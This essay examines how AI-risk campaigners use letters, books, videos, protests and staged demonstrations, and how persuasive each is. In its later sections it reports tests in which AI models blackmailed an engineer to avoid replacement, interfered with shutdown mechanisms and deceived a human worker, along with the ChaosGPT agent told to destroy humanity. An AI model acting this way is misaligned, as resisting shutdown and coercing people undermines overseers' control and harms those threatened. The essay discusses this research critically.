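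Some of these letters would be easier to turn into a bill than others. The pause letter includes a duration and a rough threshold, although the threshold was soon out of date because companies overtook GPT-4. The extinction statement includes no specific measures, so a government could satisfy it with a token step such as setting up an office with a suitable name. The 2025 statement clearly calls for a prohibition, but doesn't specify who decides that scientists agree or how much public support is enough. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", as The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* reported. He understood it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, which many other signatories might consider far too weak.

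Journalists also interpret loose wording differently. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had urged the government to slow AI down. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) said they had asked for tools to slow it down if that ever became necessary. Nolan's account is closer to the wording quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). CNN's version makes a better headline, but it could lead a legislator to believe that the industry's own staff want a slowdown now, which a company could then truthfully deny.

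A statement without a demand can still be useful. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the one-sentence 2023 statement was kept short to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. Common knowledge is something everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. Hundreds of professors who privately worried about extinction could each have stayed silent for fear of looking foolish. Once they had all seen the list of signatories, that reason for silence was much weaker. Such a statement makes it acceptable for politicians to take up an issue, but somebody else has to propose the legislation.

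A campaign could publish a broad statement for famous people to sign, together with a specific proposal for whoever agrees with it. This would fit Kingdon's view that a proposal has to be ready before the policy window opens. But the famous signatories might then disown the proposal, and reporters might cover that instead of its contents.

### Books and scenarios

The best-known book in the movement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they want an international agreement to stop its development. The book was a bestseller in the United States. Bestsellers reach far fewer people than popular videos, but readers spend hours with one argument and see how Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections.

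Some of the book's influence comes through people who may never have read it. Several placards at a San Francisco protest in November 2026 carried its title, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. MIRI had by then published a draft international agreement, modelled on the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that spelled out the demand the 2025 statement left vague. The title makes a good slogan for people who already agree, but it introduces everyone else to the issue through extinction, the theme that came last in the American and British message tests.

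AI 2027, a scenario published online in April 2025, describes month by month how companies might automate AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, wrote it with four colleagues. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and humanity loses control, and another in which the race slows down. The story gives readers some of the concrete detail that warnings about extinction usually lack. Vice-President JD Vance said in an interview that May that he had read it, but the administration continued to oppose most AI regulation.

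The year in the title of "AI 2027" helped people remember the scenario but also made it easier for critics to attack. Kokotajlo already thought 2028 more likely when it came out. If 2027 ends without events like those it describes, opponents can cite the scenario as a failed prediction, even though its authors presented it as one possible path.

### Videos by online creators

Video reaches the largest audience of any channel when campaigns pay creators who already have viewers. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored had 1.8 million.

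These viewers are also different from the people who read open letters. The Inquirer describes a fellowship in Berkeley for people who had previously made videos about subjects such as novels and climate change. For eight weeks, they had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. One of them, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI in relation to work. About 70% of her audience are women, and many of her viewers are in East Africa and the African diaspora. They probably find her more credible than they would find a computer scientist.

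Campaigners give up some control over their message when they work with video creators. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode with ControlAI, takes several views of AI seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. The need for clicks also influences the content. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. The murder detail came from deeper in Anthropic's paper, but a viewer who saw only the title would not have known that this was a test.

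In October 2026 a coalition of creators called Team Human launched the largest such campaign so far, with support from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The creators published videos asking viewers to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". CAIS said the creators had more than 300 million combined subscribers, though this is not the number of people the campaign reached.

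Subscriber counts are a poor guide to reach. They measure how many accounts follow a channel, so adding them together can count the same person more than once. If the same 30 million people followed ten creators, the combined figure would be 300 million. Some subscribers no longer use their accounts, and many of the rest won't see a given video or will scroll past it. Subscriber counts can also understate a video's reach, because people who don't subscribe can watch it. Species has a little over 300,000 subscribers, but its video about the blackmail experiment had more than 30 times as many views. Still, it is very unlikely that Team Human reached anything close to 300 million people in its first week.

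Views are a better measure, but one person can watch a video twice or stop after a few seconds. Signatures would be better still, because CAIS intends to deliver them to legislators, who will care mainly about how many come from their own constituents. The announcement came five days after the launch and included neither figure.

### How many people protest

Protests about AI risk have spread more quickly than they have grown. Pause AI UK's first protest, in 2023, consisted of two people outside Google DeepMind's London office, its director Joseph Miller told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. By May 2024 there were protests in thirteen countries, according to Gordon (2024) in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*. These must all have been small, because PauseAI (2026) called its London march of February 2026, which had just over 300 people,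 the largest ever protest specifically about AI.

Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes that march, which went past the offices of several AI companies. Pause AI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. One of Pull the Plug's founders also co-founded the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. In November Pause AI UK's marchers went to Downing Street instead.

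Trazzi's group Stop the AI Race held four protests in San Francisco between March and November 2026. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) covers the first two, and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s lower turnout estimate for July. Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) covers the third, held outside a large technology conference. Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»* ("Put AI on pause") cites the highest turnout estimate for London in November, from the Russian state news agency TASS.

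| Date | City | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 | Foot |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the whole day | Transformer |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 (organiser's count) | Financial Express |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | More than 200, or about 400 | Hindustan Times, Financial Express |
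| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 | La Nación |
| 21 November 2026 | London | Hundreds, or about 1,000 | A News, Подмосковье сегодня |

Crowd estimates vary widely. A volunteer who took part in the February march wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) that "thousands" attended. The organisers' figure of just over 300 is much more believable, because organisers rarely undercount their supporters.

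*One year of PauseAI UK* claims that attendance has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, 300 people in February would become about 710 by late November, which is consistent with both estimates for the November march. But a trend based on so few protests could easily be wrong, and even if it continued, London would not see a march of 100,000 until early 2031. Protests in San Francisco have not grown in the same way. The September protest was on a Thursday morning, which may explain its low turnout, but the November one was on a Saturday and was still smaller than the one in July. The lower turnout in November is surprising because the public learned of the Hugging Face attack only after the July march. Fewer people may have had reason to travel to San Francisco because the November protest took place in about 20 cities at once.

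Many more people sign up to campaigns than march. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people joined Pause AI UK's campaign within days in September 2026, after stories about rogue AI agents and a warning from the AI researcher Jacob Coxon. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most 5% of them came to the November march, even using the highest turnout estimate and assuming every marcher was a new recruit.

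The protesters have also changed their demands. In July they asked the head of every major AI company to commit to a pause if all the others credibly did the same. This demand suits a small group because anyone can check whether an executive has made the promise, and an executive gives up little by making it unless everyone else agrees. Hassabis had answered "I think so" when asked in January about a collective pause. In September the marchers urged San Francisco's mayor to declare a local AI emergency and called on company employees to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*. By November they wanted Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty. These demands are compatible, but changing the main demand every few months makes it harder for anyone to agree to it.

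Marchers don't all want the same thing. In London in February, Transformer's reporter heard marchers raise data centres, water use and the theft of artists' work as well as extinction. This variety helps to draw a larger crowd, but a politician looking at the crowd can't tell which law would satisfy it.

### Whether protests change votes

Large protests usually happen where people already agree with them, so comparing places with large and small protests would not show what the protests achieved. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using rainfall on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Rain kept people away from some of them. The study compares counties that had the same chance of rain on that date but different weather, so that luck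 determined which rallies were large.

Counties with dry weather during the Tea Party rallies of April 2009 later had stronger local Tea Party organisations and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Members of Congress from those areas also voted more conservatively. Each additional protester produced an estimated seven to fourteen more Republican votes. It is hard to see how rain on one April afternoon could change an election eighteen months later except through the rallies, although rain can affect politics in other ways, such as by keeping people at home on election day.

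The Tea Party multiplier of fourteen doesn't carry over to the marchers in London. The Tea Party's rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people, many of the rallies had sympathetic television coverage, and the movement could work through a major party that wanted its votes. The benefit of those rallies seems to have come from what people built afterward. An AI march might therefore be worth holding if it leaves behind local groups that call their representatives, even if it persuades few passers-by.

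In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. Nonviolent protests also brought more coverage of civil rights, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, news coverage and political speeches turned towards crime and disorder. Using rainfall again, this time in April 1968 after the assassination of Martin Luther King, Wasow estimated that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Even the lower end of that range mattered in the close 1968 election.

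The finding about violence does not hold everywhere. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Enos, Kaufman and Sands, 2019) found that local voters became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. The finding about nonviolence may not transfer to AI either. Attacks on civil rights marchers showed the country an injustice, but people who march peacefully past an AI company's office are usually not attacked, and their march reveals nothing new about AI.

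### The radical flank effect

Activists who go further than others in their movement can help the moderates by making them look reasonable by comparison, or harm them by making the whole movement look unreasonable. This is known as the radical flank effect.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, always described in the same way, and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property.

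When the second group used radical tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda had no such effect in these experiments. This result counts against a common argument in AI politics, that groups demanding a complete halt help others pass modest rules by making those rules look moderate.

In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of the same British people before and after the disruption. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and to support it more. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with the laboratory experiments.

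Both studies involved groups that people could tell apart. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg introduced the two groups to their participants, and Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades. Most people probably couldn't name two organisations that campaign on AI risk, let alone explain how Pause AI differs from Stop AI. If they think of everyone who worries about extinction as one movement, a radical act has no separate moderate group to benefit and may discredit the whole movement. The studies also measured support for the moderate organisation, which is several steps away from a law.

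### Hunger strikes, blockades and violence

AI activists have used few radical tactics, and nobody appears to have measured how those tactics affected public opinion. Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025 to demand a freeze on AI development. A hunger strike harms only the striker, so it is less likely than a blockade to anger people. It may also show that the striker is sincere, which helps a movement that critics suspect of marketing. But the experiments did not include hunger strikes, so it is unclear whether people would see one as radical enough to make other groups look moderate.

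Stop AI, a separate group that wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, prefers civil disobedience. In February 2025 it announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of OpenAI's doors in San Francisco. Police arrested three people for trespassing after they allegedly refused to leave the company's property, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The protest resembled Just Stop Oil's disruption but inconvenienced one company's staff instead of thousands of drivers, so it was certainly less visible and probably less unpopular.

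In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat. While details were still emerging, Transformer reported that the person who purportedly made the threat was, by some accounts, a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI each condemned violence.

In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Inquirer reports that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This doesn't establish who threw the bottle or why, and the newspaper does not connect the suspect to any campaign group. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, nevertheless blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". If the suspect did act out of fear of AI, Lehane could be right that the rhetoric contributed. But a frightening warning can also be accurate, and people who give one are not responsible for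 an attack they did not encourage.

Such attacks are morally wrong, and the radical flank experiments don't show that they help moderate campaigners overall, because the experiments left out several harms. An attack can injure people, and it gives the authorities a reason to watch or prosecute activists who have done nothing violent. It also draws attention away from the campaigners' cause, much as violent protests did in Wasow's study. After the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI could talk about its critics' language instead of its own products.

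Moderate groups can still influence how the public sees them. The contrast in the experiments depended on people knowing that the moderates were a separate group with different methods, so condemning violence quickly and unambiguously may help people see the difference. The condemnation will be more convincing if the group had already published rules against violence and turned away people who broke them.

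## Staging demonstrations and releasing systems to alarm the public

People who watch a protest learn that somebody is worried about AI, but little about whether the worry is justified. Some campaigners, researchers and companies try to supply evidence with a demonstration, a display meant to convince an audience of what an AI system can do or does wrong. Demonstrations can persuade people who have misunderstood the danger. They work much less well on people who resist regulation for other reasons, and they can make critics suspect a stunt or a sales pitch.

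### Films, briefings, tests and releases

Dramatised films show events that have not happened. The best-known one about AI is *Slaughterbots*, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in 2017 with a production company and money from the Future of Life Institute. Crowder (2017), who interviewed Russell about the film, says it runs just under eight minutes and opens with an arms company's chief executive on a stage, showing off a tiny drone that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge. Later, unknown attackers use swarms of these drones, all computer-generated, to kill politicians and students.

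A private demonstration shows a few officials a real system or something it helped to produce. In 2023 the biochemist Rocco Casagrande, who had tested a chatbot for Anthropic, took a box of test tubes to a White House meeting to show that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The public seems to have learned of this only when Bloomberg reported it the following year.

In a laboratory test, researchers put a system in an artificial situation and publish what it does. In an experiment that Anthropic published in May 2025, one of its Claude models worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails indicated that a new system would replace the model, and they contained embarrassing information about the engineer responsible for the replacement. The model often threatened to reveal that information.

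Developers can also release working systems partly to attract public attention. In April 2023 an anonymous developer started ChaosGPT, an automated agent that ran on OpenAI's technology and had instructions to destroy humanity. It looked up weapons on the web and posted threats on Twitter, but achieved nothing. It is unclear whether the developer meant it as a warning or a joke. A related argument is that companies should release AI systems early and often, so that society can adapt while the stakes are still low. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment". It depends on people noticing what the systems can do, though it isn't meant to frighten them.

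A film can only help people imagine a danger. A laboratory test can establish that a real system behaves badly under particular conditions. Releasing a system shows what happens when anybody can use it, but any harm is real. A private demonstration can provide evidence as strong as a good test's or as weak as a film's, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

### The argument for deliberate alarm

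Anyone who wants to alarm the public on purpose is relying on five premises:

1. People doubt the risk because they have not seen it.
2. Seeing it changes their minds.
3. The change lasts long enough to matter.
4. It leads to regulation, and not to a race to build the same thing.
5. The gain exceeds the harm that the demonstration does, including any loss of trust.

All five can be true of one demonstration and false of another, so testing them on individual cases makes more sense than asking whether alarm works in general.

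### Why people doubt the risk

Russell made *Slaughterbots* because officials did not understand what he was warning them about. He told Crowder that a very senior official at the US Defense Department had assured him, after consulting experts, that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the malevolent computer in the *Terminator* films. Russell was worried instead about cheap weapons that one person could launch by the thousand, because no human would have to steer each one.

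The film cleared up some of this confusion. Russell (2022) reports that stills from it gradually replaced pictures of Terminators in articles about autonomous weapons, and that many of his colleagues in AI thought the chief executive's presentation was real. But at the United Nations meeting in Geneva where the film premiered, the Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. A Turkish manufacturer had unveiled a small attack drone earlier that year. According to a 2021 UN report, drones of this type hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

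The ambassador may have believed what he said. Russell suspected that Russia just wanted to develop whatever weapons it liked. If so, no film could have changed its position.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued more broadly in December 2024 that demonstrations of AI programs doing things that look bad can fail to worry knowledgeable optimists. He was writing on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who worry about AI discuss it. An optimist can study a program's code and training data and answer that of course it would do that in those circumstances. Because a program follows its code, what it did will seem obvious afterwards, even to someone who would not have predicted it. The optimist therefore finds nothing surprising to worry about.

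A demonstration is evidence of danger only if it is more likely to succeed in a dangerous world than in a safe one. As an illustration, a firm sceptic might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%. If she expects an AI to misbehave in a test 90% of the time whether or not a catastrophe is coming, seeing it misbehave should not change her estimate. If she expects misbehaviour 90% of the time when a catastrophe is coming and 30% of the time otherwise, seeing it triples her odds from 1:99 to 3:99. Her estimate then rises to about 3%, so she remains fairly sceptical even after a fairly surprising demonstration.

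Byrnes thought that some people dismiss the risk because they are mistaken about how algorithms behave, some because they are mistaken about how people or institutions behave, and many because they have not thought through how the different parts of the argument fit together. A laboratory test can correct a mistake about algorithms, but it cannot refute the belief that nobody would be foolish enough to switch on the dangerous system, or that managers or governments would stop anyone who tried. The only demonstration Byrnes could think of that would refute that belief was one in which a lot of people died.

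One commenter replied that the failed demonstrations had just been weak. The commenter argued that a man who laughs at the idea that a small piece of metal could hurt him from a distance will stop laughing when someone shoots an apple out of his hand, and that the first nuclear test could probably have convinced some people who doubted nuclear weapons. Byrnes agreed that some demonstrations would change some minds. That left the practical question of how many important decision-makers a demonstration would influence and what it would require.

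A sceptic in the same discussion said a demonstration would change his mind if it contradicted something specific he believed, but not if it only showed an AI pursuing a goal that researchers had told it to pursue. He also said that no number of examples of people being foolish would persuade him to support foolish laws. Another commenter defended the demand for demonstrations, arguing that if people can gain political power by warning of dangers they never have to show, false warnings will gain them as much power as true ones.

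Byrnes's argument is convincing about expert optimists, but campaigners rarely need to win them over. Most legislators have no detailed expectations about algorithms, so a test can still surprise them. The belief that nobody would deploy a dangerous system can also be tested, but only against what people actually do. Commenters on Byrnes's post disliked demonstrations like ChaosGPT because the developer had told the program to be evil, which makes it useless as a test of whether an AI would turn on people by itself. It is better evidence that if a system is available to everybody, somebody will give it terrible instructions. An optimist can still answer that nobody would have done this with a system able to carry out the instructions.

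### Whether people believe a staged test

Most people who heard about Anthropic's blackmail experiment learned of it from a headline. The BBC's was that an AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed. Anthropic had disclosed that it invented the company and emails in the scenario and designed it to leave the model few other options, but such details are easy to lose in a retelling. The largest known audience for the experiment came from a YouTube video whose creator changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title.

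Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticised research on AI "scheming" in a paper that year, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and read human traits into the animals. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats one alarming transcript as a finding. A stronger experiment would compare how often a model makes threats with and without a reason to do so. A month after the first report, Anthropic published tests of models from several other developers, many of which also resorted to blackmail. These results showed that the behaviour was not peculiar to one model, but they did not address the objection that the situation was artificial.

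Leaving out how researchers obtained a result makes the suspicion much worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's training, tests and failures, describes how the model got a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the card does not mention the human prompts and interventions involved. The writer Yuval Noah Harari and others then repeated the story in nearly the same form. Readers who later discover what was missing have some reason to distrust the next story.

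Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests how AI systems evade human control, had a more productive argument with its critics. In 2025 it reported that some OpenAI models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated and proposed that the models did this because they had conflicting instructions, to complete the task and to allow the shutdown. The models complied once the researchers made clear which instruction took priority. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions and found that several still interfered. Readers who followed the exchange learned much more about the behaviour than those who saw only the original claim, though neither side established what a model would do outside a test.

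Palisade's founder, Jeffrey Ladish, has since put more effort into reaching the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he left Anthropic in 2022 to do research that would help policymakers, but later decided that the field had plenty of such research and lacked people to explain it. He appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary, *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube. He also found that strangers in bars and taxis were happy to talk once he told them "I think we might all die", though their interest doesn't show that he changed their opinions.

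Safety tests have to be staged, and this is the best reply to critics who object to staging. Engineers crash cars into walls on purpose, and people still accept the results. A test should resemble the conditions in which the system will be used, and the people who ran it should report how often the alarming behaviour did not occur. The tests of 2025 were open to criticism on both counts, though less so than the versions reported in headlines.

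### How long the alarm lasts

In 2019 OpenAI said it would hold back its language model GPT-2 because it was too dangerous for general release, but later released it. According to The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, nothing happened except that people became more intrigued by what OpenAI was building. The alarm faded quickly, but critics still remembered in 2026 that it had seemed false.

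Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but refused to release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described "a striking leap" in the model's scores on many tests. Trent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, quotes the card's explanation that this increase in capabilities led the company not to make the model generally available. The particular worry was that Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that criminals could use it to break into almost anything. Anthropic instead offered it to selected partners, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could repair their systems first.

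Within days of the announcement, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, had called the heads of banks to an emergency meeting about the model, according to a CNBC report relayed by CCStartup. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman set aside a column on the war with Iran to write about Mythos. Newport asked the sceptics' question in his title, *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* AI enthusiasts generally took Mythos as proof that human-level AI was near and praised Anthropic's caution, while critics were no more impressed than before. Because each side interpreted the announcement in line with its existing opinion, it probably changed few minds, though it did get bankers and software companies to act.

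Frequent alarms may also tire the public. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, argues that people in the technology industry have predicted mass unemployment, loss of control and extinction for years, that none of this has happened, and that the public no longer knows what to believe. He also accuses journalists of repeating estimates of the chance of extinction without asking for evidence. His essay is on the website of Pull the Plug, which helped to organise the London march in February 2026, so some of the industry's critics are impatient with these warnings too.

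Jones overstates his case a little. He wrote in October 2026, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, which was a small but real loss of control. People also seem not to have stopped listening, since the level of fear in the Reuters/Ipsos polls has held steady. And a warning can be reasonable even if the harm never comes. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and watched for misuse between them, as a company should when it is unsure.

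A company that issues a warning can say in advance what it expects to happen and by when, and admit afterwards if it was wrong. The warning about Mythos was easier to check than the one about GPT-2, because Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and a software company can check whether a particular flaw exists. Nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, so people who give warnings should cite such a figure less often than the evidence behind it.

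### Regulation or a race

*Slaughterbots* had hundreds of thousands of views in its first weeks and more than 2 million by late December 2017. Its director, Sugg, claims over 40 million views across thousands of platforms. Russell said at the time that a ban on autonomous weapons within ten years was less likely than not.

His pessimism was justified. In November 2026, nine years after the premiere, a UN conference in Geneva agreed only to spend two more years working on an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the experts who draft it will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. A treaty is still possible, but almost certainly not within Russell's ten years.

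A lack of public support was less of an obstacle than the consensus rule at the Geneva talks, which lets one determined government block an agreement. A poll that Russell cites found that 61% of adults in 28 countries favoured a ban, and a month before the conference, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The film may have helped to persuade some of those states, although nobody seems to have measured this. But Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel among those that opposed the plan for binding rules. Since any one of them could block it, another 40 million viewers in other countries would make little difference.

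A much cruder stunt brought a regulatory response within weeks. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire homes received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's presidential primary. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to create the recording. He testified that he was worried about the lack of rules for AI in campaigns and wanted to send a wake-up call, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. In February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, confirmed that existing law barred AI-cloned voices in robocalls (Fortune, 2024).

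This is the clearest case in which a deliberate deception about AI preceded a rule against it, but it offers campaigners little to copy. The FCC could act quickly because it was interpreting an old statute and didn't need Congress. Few companies had an interest in defending impersonations of a president. And Kramer gave his public-spirited motive after reporters had found him, so it may not have been his original motive.

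Casagrande's test tubes may also have had some influence on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which included measures to tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But officials had been worrying about biological weapons long before that meeting.

Alarm can also start a race between AI companies. ChatGPT is the best example of a release that made society pay attention to AI, but within weeks of its launch Google's managers had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot. ChatGPT's release was supposed to give society time to adapt, but it probably reduced that time. After the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked Anthropic for "fear-based marketing". According to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, OpenAI soon released a security tool and restricted access to it too. OpenAI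 had probably been building the tool already, so Mythos is weaker evidence of a race than ChatGPT.

Governments can react in the same way as companies. Another participant on LessWrong suggested that a demonstration would be frightening enough if it made leaders of several countries feel personally threatened at once, while remaining closer to a very good prank than to an injury. This might well get their attention, but a president who sees that a machine could threaten him may decide that his country must have it first. Russell's argument in Geneva that autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction pleased the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela much more than those of the United States and Britain, which had a military lead to protect.

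Demonstrations are less likely to encourage a race when competitors already know what is possible, as they often do. More than a dozen countries were developing autonomous weapons when Russell wrote in 2022, and the Turkish drone was public before his film was, so *Slaughterbots* can hardly have given anyone the idea. The risk also depends on what a demonstration shows. Rivals who see a powerful system learn what is possible and may conclude that it is worth having, but they have less reason to want a system that ignores its operator. Campaigners who fear a race should therefore prefer to show failures, even though displays of power usually make better films.

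### Danger claims as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's inflated claims and turns them into fears. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a page for a podcast episode with Vinsel as the guest, calls it a kind of "techno doomerism" and suggests that people who say a technology could ruin everyone are often selling something. Vinsel was mainly criticising critics, who give a company free advertising when they repeat that its product is all-powerful. Jones and others now also apply the word to companies that talk about the dangers of their own products.

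In 2026 it became common to accuse AI companies of alarming the public to promote themselves. Quanta Magazine suggests that they publish frightening stories because this is the best advertising "money can't buy". *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that stories of rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors, while the companies themselves are the greater threat. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) similarly argues that warnings of extinction advertise how powerful the technology is. To explain why such warnings could work, The Straits Times cites studies going back to the 1940s, which found that people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their own case, especially to sceptical listeners. It also notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it announced Mythos.

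Frightening claims about AI seem to be bad advertising to the general public, but they could still attract buyers and investors. Fast Company cites an NBC poll from March 2026 in which 57% said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and suspects that executives' gloom is partly to blame. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' low opinion of AI. But a bank's head of security who reads that a model can break into any browser may dislike this and still want access to the model, and an investor may draw a similar conclusion. None of these critics measures sales or investment before and after a warning, which would test whether such claims work as advertising.

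A commercial motive makes a claim weaker evidence, though not necessarily false. If a company would call its product dangerous whether or not it was, its warning gives the audience no information. Actions that cost the company money are more informative. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales by withholding Mythos. *Behold Mythos!* describes how, in June, the company launched a successor, Mythos 5, along with a version for general use that refuses requests about subjects such as security and biology. A sceptic can reasonably say that the publicity was worth more to Anthropic than the lost sales. Suspicion of a commercial motive applies much less to people who leave a company, such as Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic when he warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

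Campaigners can end up advertising AI companies' products even when they have nothing to sell themselves. They can reduce this risk by describing exactly what a system did, including where it performed badly, and by using adjectives like "superhuman" only when a test supports them.

### Harm and lost trust

Kramer's robocall did direct harm by reaching voters two days before the primary, and prosecutors called it an attack on the integrity of the election. Nobody knows how many people it kept at home. Kramer maintained that "we get a better country and better democracy" because of what he had done. In September 2024 the FCC imposed the $6 million fine it had proposed in May (FCC, 2024). A jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

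The deception also hurt Kramer's allies. He had been working for Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against Biden. Free Speech Project quotes Phillips as saying he was "disgusted" and hoped the authorities would investigate. An AI campaign that deceived people to prove that AI can deceive people could expect its supporters to react the same way. The method is also wrong in itself, because it uses people without their consent and takes something from them, in this case perhaps a vote.

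Tests carry some danger even when researchers mean well. A commenter on Byrnes's post recalled that the Chernobyl disaster happened during a safety test. A researcher who gives a capable AI system bad instructions to see what it does is relying on containment, but the attack on Hugging Face began inside an evaluation. ChaosGPT could be left running in 2023 because it was incompetent, but repeating the experiment with a 2026 model connected to the internet would be reckless.

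Films can't escape as released systems can, but they can damage their makers' credibility with experts. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), judged that the film worked well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban, because its slick production hid leaps of logic. He objected, among other things, to how easily terrorists in the film obtain large numbers of drones. Crowder asked Russell whether the chief executive's boast in the film that nothing could stop the drones was just salesmanship. Russell agreed that a salesman would say so but added that he knew of no effective defence, in an exchange that viewers of the film did not hear.

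### Who sees it, how it is explained and who checks it

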